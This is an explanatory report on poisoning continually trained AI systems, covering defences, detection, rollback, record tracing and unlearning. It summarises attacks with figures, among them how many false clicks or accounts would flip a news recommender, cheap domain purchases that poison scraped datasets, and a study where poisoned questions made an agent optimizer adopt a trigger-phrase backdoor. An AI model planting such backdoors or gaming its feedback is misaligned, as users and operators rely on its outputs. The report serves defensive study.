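A model on somebody's phone or laptop could learn from that person alone. Such a model has so little data each night that a few misleading reactions can make up much of it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied when such learning helps and when it does harm, using 127 simulated runs of up to a year. The models, which had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful.

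Most of the runs used a simulated shop in which the model had to find and buy a suitable product. When the model was judged by the true outcome, its average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it judged its own work, its score reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. In year-long runs, a version that also took the user's comments into account peaked at 52 and ended the year at 5.

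Kongsilp then used a separate model, which didn't change during a run, to judge each attempt from the user's reaction. An early version of this judge mistook polite thanks for approval. When the model being trained bought nothing for one simulated shopper, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction the top score. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after the model learned from one to three such reactions on the first night.

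A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It classified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of the five runs that used it scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of the runs that used the true outcome. By day 60, those four had declined to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. The cause of the decline is unknown. The strict judge accepted only about two lessons a day, which may have contributed, but other runs kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

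Users can also give honest, clear feedback that is wrong. In simulated customer service, the customers couldn't see whether the model had made the right change in the company's database. They often thanked it after a failure, and 80% of what the judge accepted was failed work. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. It also fell to 13% when the model learned only from true successes, most of which involved airline bookings, so false approval wasn't the only problem. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant.

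The two-week runs in the shop that learned from more failures generally ended with lower scores. This is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures. The first night is better evidence because all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or below.

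The users were all simulated, and in the shop the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. Larger models may judge themselves better and decline less. Still, searching for malicious accounts wouldn't solve the problem found in customer service, because the customers were sincere and the judge had understood them correctly. If a coding assistant's users can't tell that its code is insecure, their approval could reinforce that code in the same way.

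## Checking and limiting contributions before training

The news site can reject a false click when the browser reports it, when a server receives it, while it is stored, or when the trainer reads the batch. A check at one point doesn't stop false clicks that an attacker inserts at a later one.

### Event keys

The site's server can sign each event key by attaching a code that only someone with the server's secret can compute. If the signature also covers the time and the article shown, an outsider cannot invent a key or use one from a showing of A to report a click on B. They have to make about 410 visits instead of sending 45 invented clicks.

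A key should also work only once and expire. If a key could be reused, an outsider who had seen B once could report 41 clicks on it, giving B 101 clicks in 1,001 showings, just ahead of A. If keys never expired, someone could collect them for weeks and use them all in one update cycle. MSN's join service waited ten minutes for a click, so a site like that could make keys expire after ten minutes without losing any clicks it now counts.

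These measures don't hinder an attacker inside the pipeline. The server signs the key before the reader reacts, so the signature can't cover the reward, and the attacker can change the reward without invalidating the signature.

### Accounts and caps

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that an attacker can inject data into a system trained on user data "simply by creating a user account". The site can limit each account's influence by counting only one click per account in each update cycle. The attacker then needs 41 accounts to make the 41 false clicks. Keeping B in front on later days takes about 360 accounts, though the attacker can reuse them every day.

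A cap per cycle is too loose when updates are frequent. With 20 updates a day, three accounts would be enough to win the first update, and about 20 could hold the lead all day by clicking once in every cycle. A daily cap would raise the number of accounts needed to hold the lead all day to nearly 400.

Identity checks, such as requiring a phone number or payment card, make it more expensive to create many accounts. Spammers have used programs to create thousands of Gmail accounts. These checks don't stop a seller who recruits real customers to post reviews, as some Amazon sellers have done.

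Caps also discard honest data. Suppose the day's 960 clicks came from 800 readers. Counting only one click per reader discards 160 honest clicks, and if both articles lose the same proportion, A keeps 750 and B keeps 50. The attacker then needs only 34 false clicks. A cap of one click per account *per article* avoids most of this loss, because few honest readers click the same article twice in a day. It restricts the attacker just as much, since all their clicks go to B.

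Many readers never log in. If only 30% of visits came from logged-in readers and the site ignored the rest, B would have about 18 clicks in 300 showings, and 13 false clicks would put it ahead. An attacker would need 13 accounts that pass the identity check, but the site would lose 70% of its data.

The cap also needs an identifier on every click, so the site would record what each person reads instead of only counting clicks. The site could replace the account name with a code computed from the name and a secret that it destroys every night. That is enough for a daily cap, but the operator could no longer see that the same accounts had clicked on B all week, or remove a banned account's earlier clicks. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends both masking personal data and tracking provenance, which an operator has to trade off against each other.

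### Signatures, logs and permissions inside the pipeline

The server that receives a click can sign the whole message, including the reward, before passing it on. An attacker who then alters the reward in transit invalidates the signature. The simplest signatures use one secret for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a click at the join can also forge one. Public-key signatures avoid this by using separate keys for signing and checking.

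Signatures don't help the join service detect dropped messages. From the second day, the in-transit attacker can keep B ahead of A just by dropping 41 of the messages that report clicks on A. If the receiving server numbers its messages consecutively, the join service can detect missing ones from gaps in the numbering.

Once records reach the store, an *append-only log* makes later edits visible. It relies on a *hash*, a short code computed from data so that finding different data with the same code is impractical. Each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing one recorded click changes every hash after it. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recompute the hashes, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash where the intruder can't change it.

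Under the NSA guidance, the operator also stores each changed item as a new entry, signed by the person who made the change. Before each training run, the operator verifies the database's certificate, and if the check fails, they abort the run and audit the database. The guidance allows operators to delete old material when they have to, so a job like Meta's daily rebuild needs a log of its deletions.

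The collecting service can also hash and sign each finished batch for the trainer to check. This detects only changes made after signing. If the news site signs at midnight, the signature also covers the 41 edits the intruder made before then. Signing each record on arrival, or a small batch every few minutes, leaves much less time for tampering.

Hashes can protect scraped data too. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from that domain. According to the NSA, $1,000 often buys enough domains for effective poisoning, and $60 was enough for one image dataset. If the list includes a hash of each item, the downloader can discard anything that has changed, though this also discards legitimately updated pages.

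These signatures don't help if one account can both edit clicks and sign them. The collecting service should be able to add records but not start training, and the trainer should be able to read records but not write them. The same separation should apply to employees and to coding agents like the one in Irregular's experiment. It slows legitimate repairs, because an engineer who finds a broken field needs a colleague to fix it. Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* also advises recording who changed training data, what they changed and when.

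| Control | Stored-data attacker | In-transit attacker | Feedback-only attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, expiring, single-use event keys | No effect | No effect | Stops invented and repeated clicks, but not false clicks from real visits |
| Identity checks and caps | No effect on edits after the check | No effect on changes after the check | Raises the number and price of accounts |
| Signed and numbered click messages | Exposes edits to rewards, if the trainer checks the original signatures | Exposes altered and dropped messages after the receiving server | No effect |
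| Append-only log | Exposes edits and deletions | Preserves whatever reached it, true or false | Helps the operator find and remove records later |
| Signed, hashed batches | Exposes edits made after signing | No effect before signing | No effect |
| Separate permissions | Limits what one insider or stolen password can do | Limits what one insider or stolen password can do | No effect |

A signature proves who sent a record, but not that the sender was honest. If B's author pays 41 people with real accounts to click on it, the signatures on their clicks will all be valid. According to the NSA guidance, content credentials, which are signed notes on where a picture or video came from, also can't show whether the content is "true".

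### Testing whether a source does harm

Provenance can also help an operator judge the data. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) group records by a feature such as the device, account or software version they came from. They train one model on all the data and another without the records from one source, then compare the two on a set of trusted records. If the model does better without the source, they drop it and move on to the next.

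An older method, Reject on Negative Impact, tests each record by training the model with and without it. Testing all the records from one source together can detect more, because a single record seldom changes a model noticeably, but all the records from a compromised device may. It also requires far fewer training runs, one per source instead of at least one per record.

Baracaldo and colleagues simulated ten honest devices and two compromised ones, which together sent 1,000 records, 200 of them poisoned. Without a defence, the poison lowered accuracy by about 20%. The defence began to help with 120 trusted records, and with 280 it did almost as well as removing exactly the poisoned records.

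The method did worse in other settings. When each device sent 100 records, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised. When each sent 50 records and only 10% of devices were compromised, accuracy was 83.4% with the method and 85.8% without any defence. Wrongly dropping an honest device can reduce accuracy more than the poisoned data does.

When no trusted data exists, Baracaldo and colleagues split all the records at random into a training half and a test half, and they test a source by removing its records from both. To show why, they added 30 poisoned points to 200 honest ones and trained a simple classifier whose boundary should have been at 0. The poison moved the boundary to 2.84, and removing it from the training half brought the boundary back to −0.20. But accuracy on the test half fell from 82% to 78%, because that half still contained poison, which the corrected model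 no longer matched. When they removed the source from both halves, accuracy rose to 93%. They ran no larger test of this version.

The method assumes that sources act independently. On the news site, 41 accounts with one false click each would defeat it, because removing any one of them changes B's click rate by about 0.1 percentage points, the same as removing one of the 60 honest clicks. The operator would have to test the accounts as a group, which would require knowing what they had in common, such as a network or a sign-up date.

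The site would also need trusted clicks. With 500 trusted showings of each article, the difference between click rates of 6% and 10% is about 2.3 standard deviations, barely enough for a confident decision. A site with that much trusted data could use it directly to choose between A and B. The method makes more sense for larger models, which need far more data for training than for a test.

### Letting separate models vote

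*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits the influence of bad records without trying to identify them. It divides the records into groups that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each group, and has the models vote on the answer. Wang and Feizi's temporal aggregation also uses voting, but divides the records by time period. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its group. An operator who wants to limit each contributor's influence can group records by account, so that everything an account submits goes to one model.

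If 50 models vote 34 to 16, eight poisoned groups cannot change the answer, however many false records they contain. Each group can switch only one vote, so the result would still be 26 to 24. A ninth poisoned group could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and the answer would then depend on the rule for ties.

However, the guarantee covers eight *groups*, and 41 accounts assigned at random to 50 groups would reach about 28 of them. Voting therefore works best together with controls that make accounts hard to get. If the operator assigns records to groups by their contents, as in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), an intruder in the data store who edits one record may move it to another group and affect two models instead of one.

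Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answer for at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of objects. Each model trains on a small share of the data, which is enough to learn digits but much less adequate for photographs. According to the more general conjecture in the 2022 paper, a training set of N records can tolerate a number of poisoned records roughly proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean records a learner needs to predict accurately. If the conjecture is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

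The news site is a poor candidate by this standard because clicks are so noisy. Each of the 50 groups would have only about 20 showings of B, so B would beat A by luck in about 11 of them and start with those votes. In many of the other groups, a single extra click would put B ahead. An intruder who could see the groups would need only about 16 well-placed edits to give B a majority, compared with 41 to put B ahead if the site used the plain average.

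Voting could help more where a few records can change a model completely. Souly and colleagues needed between 100 and 250 documents to plant a backdoor in one language model. If that held for each of 50 models, an attacker would need at least 2,500 documents to corrupt half of them. But the operator would have to train 50 language models, each on a fiftieth of the data, and find a way to count their votes even though they would write different sentences.

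### Why filters miss valid-looking records

Many operators start by deleting records that look unusual. This works against values that no honest user could produce, such as a reward of −5 on a site where a click counts as 1. A false click has the same values as an honest one, so no filter that checks records one at a time can separate them.

The day's total is more informative, since 101 clicks on B is far above the usual 60. But it doesn't show which 41 are false, and B may have become popular. A filter that deleted the whole surplus would stop the attack but also prevent the site from detecting a successful article. The corruption-tolerant bandit algorithms avoid this choice by keeping doubtful records and limiting their effect.

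NIST describes the same trade-off for larger models. Cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a large share of it than against a small, stealthy attack. NIST also cites a finding that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural pattern in the data without some assumption about the attack. In one real case, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, and the service then misclassified that family.

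Filters can still limit the damage. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* shows how to calculate an approximate upper limit on the harm that a broad family of attacks can do to a learner that removes outliers before training. An operator could use this limit to judge whether a filter is strict enough, instead of testing it only on attacks they know.

### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, the training data never leaves users' devices. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses this method to train the model that predicts the next word. The server sends the current model to a small selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and returns an *update*, the difference between the new weights and the old ones. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round.

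Federated learning protects privacy but removes most of the controls above. The operator can't read the records, count them or compare them with an earlier copy. Some systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the sum of the model updates, so the operator can't inspect any single contribution.

A server that can see individual updates has several ways to limit them. *Norm-bounding* sets a maximum size τ. If an update's length exceeds τ, the server multiplies the update by τ/length, which keeps its direction and shortens it to τ. The *trimmed mean* treats each weight separately, discards the m highest and m lowest values, and averages the rest. Suppose five phones propose these changes to one weight:

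> proposed changes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 9
> plain average: 9.8 / 5 = 1.96
> each change limited to 0.5: 1.3 / 5 = 0.26
> highest and lowest discarded: 0.7 / 3 = 0.23

Computing a trimmed mean requires sorting the phones' values for every weight, which takes a lot of computation with thousands of phones and millions of weights. Norm-bounding takes about as much computation as a plain average. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't trim them, and each phone has to prove that its update is within the norm limit.

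Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research had exaggerated the danger to such systems. Earlier papers on attacks assumed that the attacker could control up to 25% of the participants, which would mean 250 million phones for Gboard, with its roughly one billion installations. They consider 0.1% realistic for an attacker who only feeds false data to phones, and 0.01% for one who breaks into them and sends any update they like. At their estimate of $25 a phone, buying 0.01% of Gboard's installations, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to break into the phones and keep up with changes to the app.

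At these shares, even the plain average seemed fairly robust. In tests with handwritten characters, photographs and shopping data, false data usually lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. Arbitrary updates did more harm, lowering accuracy on the shopping data from 85.4% to 76.4%. The paper reports inconsistent losses for the handwritten characters, with 2 points for false data and 10 for arbitrary updates in the introduction, but about 5 and 2 in the results section. With norm-bounding or a trimmed mean, accuracy fell by less than one point in most tests, even when the attacker controlled 1% of participants.

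The reassuring result for plain averaging depends on how Shejwalkar and colleagues measured accuracy, which was to take the best the model reached in any round. With plain averaging, a single arbitrary update can ruin the model and prevent further learning, so the best round may have come before the server first selected a compromised phone. With 50 phones per round and 0.01% compromised, the server selects a compromised phone about once in 200 rounds. A deployed learner trains indefinitely, so its operator should expect this to happen. The results with size limits are more useful for such a system. In one test of 5,000 rounds, with arbitrary updates from 0.1% of participants, accuracy fell by less than five points with norm-bounding and did not fall with the trimmed mean.

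Limiting how much data each phone may use also worked against false data. The strongest attacks gave a compromised phone about 1,000 times as many records as an ordinary one. The server can't see how many records a phone used, so the app on the phone has to enforce the limit. The limit works against an attacker who can only feed the app false data, but not against one who has taken over the phone.

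These results also depend on the service having dealt with fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that it has, and say that a service facing millions of them should fix that before using federated learning. They also study only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, not attempts to get one article promoted or one phrase suggested. They note that simple false labels can plant a backdoor despite the best defences, and they cite earlier work in which a single attacker made a model trained with plain averaging misclassify a chosen example every time.

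Later assessments support this division. NIST agrees that lowering a federated model's overall accuracy usually requires control of a large share of the participants. It also warns that attackers can design updates to pass the robust averaging rules, and that limits on update size are only partly effective and usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Most backdoors fade after the compromised participants stop taking part, but they last longer if the attacker puts them in weights that the model rarely uses. *SoK* (2025) provides a common benchmark for the attacks and defences.

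### What the official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 report is the most cautious of the current documents about these defences. NIST says ordinary performance measures can usually detect attacks on general accuracy, but calls attacks on chosen cases "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It also cites a proof that no defence can always stop attacks on a whole subgroup of cases. For such attacks, it suggests controlling access, cleaning and validating the data, and keeping records of provenance and integrity, but says only that these measures reduce some of the risk. This applies to the news site, whose attacker wants one particular article promoted.

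In May 2025, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their partners issued guidance that recommends signatures, hashes and logs, which are sound protection against somebody who tampers with stored data. For scraped data, the guidance suggests a form of voting, in which a developer trusts an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites.

Two parts of the NSA's advice on detecting and diluting poison need qualification. The NSA says that slow changes in a model's performance more likely come from *data drift*, a natural change in the incoming data, and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it would miss a steady attack, such as three edits in every small batch. The NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison if the poisoned examples are few. Souly and colleagues later found that this can fail against a backdoor,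 even with few poisoned examples.

The list by OWASP (2026), a community organisation that ranks software security risks, covers only applications built on language models. Its entry on data and model poisoning now includes the subversion of fine-tuning and fell from fourth place in 2025 to fifth in August 2026, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A practitioner vote determined three-quarters of the ranking. The rest came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

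Poisoning dropped a place because another risk, giving AI agents too much freedom to act, rose from sixth to third. The list ranks risks against each other, so the drop doesn't show that poisoning has become rarer. Public databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, and an operator who never tracked where the data came from would have had little chance of noticing a poisoned record.

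## Testing an update and undoing a poisoned one

Some false clicks will get past the controls on the news site's data. The operator can still catch them after the night's training, by testing the new model before every reader gets it. A cautious release has four steps:

1. Compare the new checkpoint with the last good one on test data that did not come through the site's own feedback channel.
2. Give the new model to a small random share of visitors and keep the old one for everybody else.
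3. Watch the results for chosen groups of visitors as well as the overall average.
4. Decide in advance which results will halt the release, and let a program enforce the rule if updates are frequent.

AWS also advises operators to run new and earlier models on the same test sets, look for new weaknesses in particular areas, and set alerts for outputs outside agreed limits. A permanent test set works well for a spam filter because old spam messages still count as spam. The news site's articles change daily, so it needs fresh test data, for instance from a paid panel of readers who choose between headlines. Panels are small and expensive, so the site also needs a trial on live visitors.

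### What a trial release can detect

Suppose the site uses the poisoned model, which favours B, for 1,000 of the next day's 10,000 visits. Those visits bring about 64 clicks, a rate of 6.4%, while the old model gets 9.6% on the other 9,000. The difference is 3.8 standard deviations, so a rule that halts the release at three would probably stop it that evening. The site loses about 32 clicks, compared with 320 if it had used the poisoned model for every visit that day.

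An attacker can falsify the trial too, because it relies on the same click reports. An intruder who can edit the trial's records needs 32 more false clicks to hide the difference. An outsider doesn't know which visits belong to the trial. They would have to make about 400 more visits and click on B every time it appeared, 72 times in all. The trial therefore nearly doubles the work of an attack but doesn't prevent it.

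An attack on a small group can also be hard to see in an overall average. If the poisoned model favours B only for 1% of visitors, the site loses about three clicks a day out of 960. Even within that group, the operator would need about 760 visits, or eight days of data, before the fall in clicks reached three standard deviations. The operator can immediately count how many of the group's recommendations changed, as in the side-effect fraction, because that count doesn't depend on clicks.

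Watching more groups produces more false alarms. With 50 groups and an alarm at two standard deviations below normal, chance alone would cause about one false alarm a day. At three standard deviations, it would cause about one every two weeks, but the operator would miss smaller attacks. It makes sense to watch only a few groups that someone has reason to target, such as voters in one region before an election.

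### Safeguards computed from the same rewards

The Decision Service uses inverse-propensity estimates to calculate, while the system runs, how well other rules would have done on the same visits. A dashboard showed these estimates within about ten seconds of a completed interaction. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that an operator could automatically roll back a model that does much worse than the previous best model would have done, or raise an alert when it does worse than a simple baseline. Several customers planned such alerts but had not yet put them into production.

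These safeguards are useful against software faults, but they take the logged rewards as true. After the intruder has added 41 false clicks, the estimates for the news site are

> always show B: (101 / 0.1) / 10,000 = 0.101
> always show A: (900 / 0.9) / 10,000 = 0.100

The safeguard would therefore approve the poisoned model. If the attacker then stopped, the next day's honest clicks would give estimates of 0.06 for B and 0.10 for A, and the operator would get an alert. An in-transit attacker could prevent the alert by erasing 41 of A's 100 clicks that day, which would lower A's estimate to 0.059.

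Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, attacked five estimators of this general kind. They altered 3% to 5% of the recorded situations, such as a patient's measurements, to distort the estimated value of a good treatment rule. The error exceeded 340% in a simulated HIV treatment task and 100% in a standard control problem. Their attacker knew the data and the method, and the tasks involved sequences of decisions, where errors can accumulate. The estimators that use propensities also had to infer them from the data, whereas the Decision Service logs them. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a news site, although altered data can distort its estimates too.

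One of the more robust methods in these tests divides the weighted rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records. On the news site, this would still give 0.101 for B, because the false clicks look like genuine ones. The operator needs rewards from another source, and a better formula can't replace them. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o because users' approval both helped to train the model and counted in its favour before release.

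### A backdoor that passes the test

Separate test data can be poisoned too. Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* using SkillOpt, a program that improves an AI agent by editing a page of written instructions, called a Skill, rather than the agent's weights. The agent reads the Skill before every task. SkillOpt runs the agent on training questions, compares the results with reference answers, and has a language model propose edits after failures. The edited Skill replaces the old one only if it scores higher on separate validation questions.

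The attacker could only contribute questions and reference answers. Each poisoned question began with a certain tag, and a fixed phrase replaced the correct answer. The attacker wanted SkillOpt to write a rule telling the agent to give that phrase whenever it saw the tag. In one experiment, Koh and colleagues poisoned 10 of 100 training questions and varied the number of poisoned validation questions:

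| Poisoned validation questions, of 100 | Starting Skill's score | What happened to the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | SkillOpt proposed it but never adopted it |
| 5 | 61% | Adopted and kept |
| 10 | 57% | Adopted and kept |
| 20 | 50% | Adopted and kept |

The language model that writes the edits never sees the validation answers, so poisoned ones can't create the rule, but they can raise the score of a Skill that contains it. In the run with ten poisoned validation questions, the Skill containing the rule gave the attacker's answer to all ten and answered 67 of the 90 genuine questions correctly. It scored 77%, higher than the existing Skill's 70%. If the existing Skill gave none of the attacker's answers, it had answered 70 genuine questions correctly, so the test let a worse Skill replace it.

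Clean validation data did not stop a larger attack. Koh and colleagues poisoned 30% of 400 training questions and left the validation questions alone, and SkillOpt adopted the exact rule in all three runs. The final Skills produced the attacker's phrase on all 200 test questions with the tag and on none of the 200 without it. In the one run with an unpoisoned comparison, the poisoned Skill answered 169 of 200 ordinary questions correctly and the clean one answered 171.

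The clean validation questions didn't contain the tag, so the rule could barely change the score. But SkillOpt accepts or rejects a batch of edits as a whole, so a harmful edit can be accepted along with a useful one. In a separate test, adding a neutrally worded version of the rule left the average score at 17.0%. A useful edit alone raised it to 37.3%, and the two together raised it to 37.8%. An operator who removed one edit at a time and scored the rest would have seen that the rule contributed almost nothing, and could have dropped it. Koh and colleagues suggest this kind of test but have not evaluated it as a defence.

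Each row of the table comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference between 0 and 5. Chance matters in this system, because 5 poisoned questions among 50 were enough in one run and 20 among 200 were not in another. All the results come from one optimizer and one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. On a harder spreadsheet task, SkillOpt kept no exact rule in any of three runs, even when the attacker also poisoned 10 of the 40 validation tasks. The experiments support protecting the validation data, but also show that this isn't enough against a backdoor.

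### Breaking news or an attack

Suppose B's clicks jump overnight from 60 to 150 in 1,000 showings. Either somebody has added 90 false clicks, or B has become much more popular. If the jump is false and the site releases the new model, it loses 320 clicks. If the jump is real and the site keeps the old model, it loses 400 clicks, getting 1,050 instead of 1,450. An operator who has to choose immediately should hold back the update only if they think the chance of an attack is above 56%.

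A short trial is better than either choice. The site could divide the first 2,000 visits evenly between the two models and keep the one with more clicks. It would choose wrongly less than 1% of the time and would lose at most about 40 clicks during the trial. This again assumes that the attacker can't falsify the trial. The operator could also ask an editor, who would know within minutes whether B was breaking news.

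The NSA guidance treats poisoning and data drift as separate risks, but both can produce the same change in an operator's figures. Programs called *drift detectors* raise an alarm when a model's pattern of errors changes. *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested one on five learners that classified network traffic from household devices. One learner, a simple decision tree, set off 13 alarms on clean data, 13 when 40% of its training labels were wrong, and 10 when all of them were. Another learner's alarms rose from 0 to 15 when 40% of the labels were wrong, so an operator could not have used one threshold for both.

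The researchers also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. In one case, only 1 of 24 alarms did. But with 40% of the records poisoned, about ten of 24 randomly timed alarms should have, so the check may have compared the wrong records. The 13 alarms on clean data are better evidence that an alarm doesn't prove an attack. The study used a single dataset and didn't repeat its runs.

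An attacker may also target the drift detector. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) proposed a detector designed to withstand poisoned records. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), Yang, Lie and Papernot found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the accompanying drift detectors. Testing a classifier therefore gives little evidence of whether its detector would survive the same attack.

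### Going back to a clean model

Once the operator has good reason to suspect poisoning, they should first close off the attacker's access, since otherwise the attacker can simply repeat the attack. The Decision Service has most of what the remaining steps require:

1. **Restore a checkpoint.** The store keeps each model under its own identifier. The client library uses the newest model by default, so the operator has to specify the old one or the next update will replace it.
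2. **Freeze the intake.** The trainer stops, but the site keeps recording visits. The queues hold seven days of messages. After that, the operator has only the copy in the store, which an intruder may have edited.
3. **Find the responsible records**, and with them the date of the first one. The restored checkpoint may itself be poisoned if the attack started earlier than the operator thought.
4. **Remove or correct them.** If an intruder changed 41 of B's non-clicks into clicks, deleting those records would leave B with 60 clicks in 959 showings, slightly too high. Changing them back gives the true 60 in 1,000.
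5. **Replay the rest** in the original order, starting from the last checkpoint that predates the first poisoned record.

The Decision Service can repeat a training run exactly because it logs the order in which the learner processed its records and each reset of the learning rate. Before removing any records, the operator can replay the suspect period. If the result differs from the model that went live, somebody may have changed the stored records after training or replaced the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues traced several faults, including one case of missing data, by finding the point where a replay diverged from the original run. They had not tested exact replay with several learners working in parallel.

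Replay also takes time. At the learner's speed of 2,000 records a second, the news site could replay a week of records in 35 seconds, but a site with 1,000 requests a second would need a week to clear a week's backlog, because new records keep arriving. Freezing the model during the replay hurts a news site. MSN's click rates fell when it used an old policy.

### Why the old model is not enough

Restoring the model without cleaning the data can make the poisoning last longer. In the version of the news site that averages over seven days, the attacker added 281 false clicks to the last day's records. If the operator does nothing, the next day's 9,000 showings of B correct B's average, and A is the favourite again after one bad day.

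If the operator instead restores the old model and leaves the false clicks in the store, the site shows B only 1,000 times, too few to outweigh the false clicks. B still has 701 clicks in 7,000 showings over the seven days, just above A's 10%, so the next update favours B again. This can happen every night until the poisoned day leaves the window.

The operator also has to check the records collected while the poisoned model was running. On the news site, these clicks are honest and can stay in the data, because the operator can use the logged probabilities to correct for B's extra showings. But the records contain only 1,000 showings of A, so the estimate for A is less precise. The clicks also enter readers' histories, so a click on B becomes part of the context for later recommendations.

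The problem is more serious for a coding assistant, because satisfied users who keep a poisoned version's insecure code can train the next version to write more of it. An operator who has logged the model's identifier with each choice, as the Decision Service does, can at least separate these records from the others. Cursor's method needs feedback on the version it is about to change, so after restoring an older Composer, Cursor might have to collect new feedback instead of replaying what users gave to later versions. The operator also has to check any other models trained on the same records.

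### Finding the responsible records

For a neural network, an operator may be able to trace one bad output back to the training records that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts with the complete training data and an input that the poisoned model misclassified. The method sorts the training records into two clusters by their estimated effect on the model's parameters, then adjusts the model to forget one cluster. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer, that cluster probably did not cause it, and the method rules the cluster out. It repeats this on the remaining records until it can't divide or exclude any more.

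Across nine tests with images and malware, at least 98.4% of the records flagged by Shan and colleagues' tracing method were poisoned, and the method found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. Each search took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours. An older approach, *influence functions*, estimates the effect of each record separately. It scored below 69% on both measures for a small image dataset and had not finished after 15 days on a large one. Shan and colleagues attribute the low scores to poisoned records working as a group, so that each has little effect by itself.

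In one test, the attacker poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images. At the reported rates, the method would miss about 55 of them and wrongly flag about 25 clean ones. The poisoned records it misses may contribute less to the attack than the others. In a different test, removing the records the method missed reduced the attack's success by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 for removing an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned records.

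This method would not help the news site, where every click on B affects the average equally. The site needs provenance, such as the accounts behind the clicks or an earlier copy of the log. Provenance matters for neural networks too, because Shan and colleagues' method identifies records but not who supplied them. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to federated learning, looking for the malicious participants directly.

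Tracing is less reliable for language models. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests tracing methods on fine-tuned models of seven or eight billion parameters by planting known poison and checking whether each method ranks it highest. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from a suspicious output, then look for the training texts on which the model's predictions change most. Their method outperforms earlier ones, but they still describe finding the most influential training data as an open problem.

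*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution method can give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports their claim. So an operator should compare several methods before blaming a supplier or banning an account.

### Retraining or unlearning

The news site can remove a false click by subtracting it from a total. A neural network has no such total, and retraining it from scratch may cost too much. *Machine unlearning* methods are meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data.

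In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods with access to every poisoned record and up to 10% of the original training compute. None matched retraining across all the attacks. The simplest method, more training on the clean records, came close when the attack had only lowered general accuracy. In one test, it raised a poisoned image classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it usually failed to remove backdoors or attacks on chosen images, which are harder for an operator to notice.

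Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning methods can leave traces of poison in a model, which they checked on simpler linear models. Poisoned records move a model further than ordinary ones do, so reversing their effect takes more computation. They also move it in directions that clean data hardly affects, so further training on clean data doesn't undo the shift. Most of the methods looked successful on a common test of unlearning, which measures how well an observer can tell whether a record was in the training data, even when traces of the poison remained. The largest model in the study had 355 million parameters, so the results may differ for current language models.

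*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method almost eliminated backdoors without the original training data and with little loss of ordinary performance. The method uses a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption to calculate a correction to the model's weights, so an operator must first learn what kind of corruption to imitate. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied a lot with the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned records but not with 5,000.

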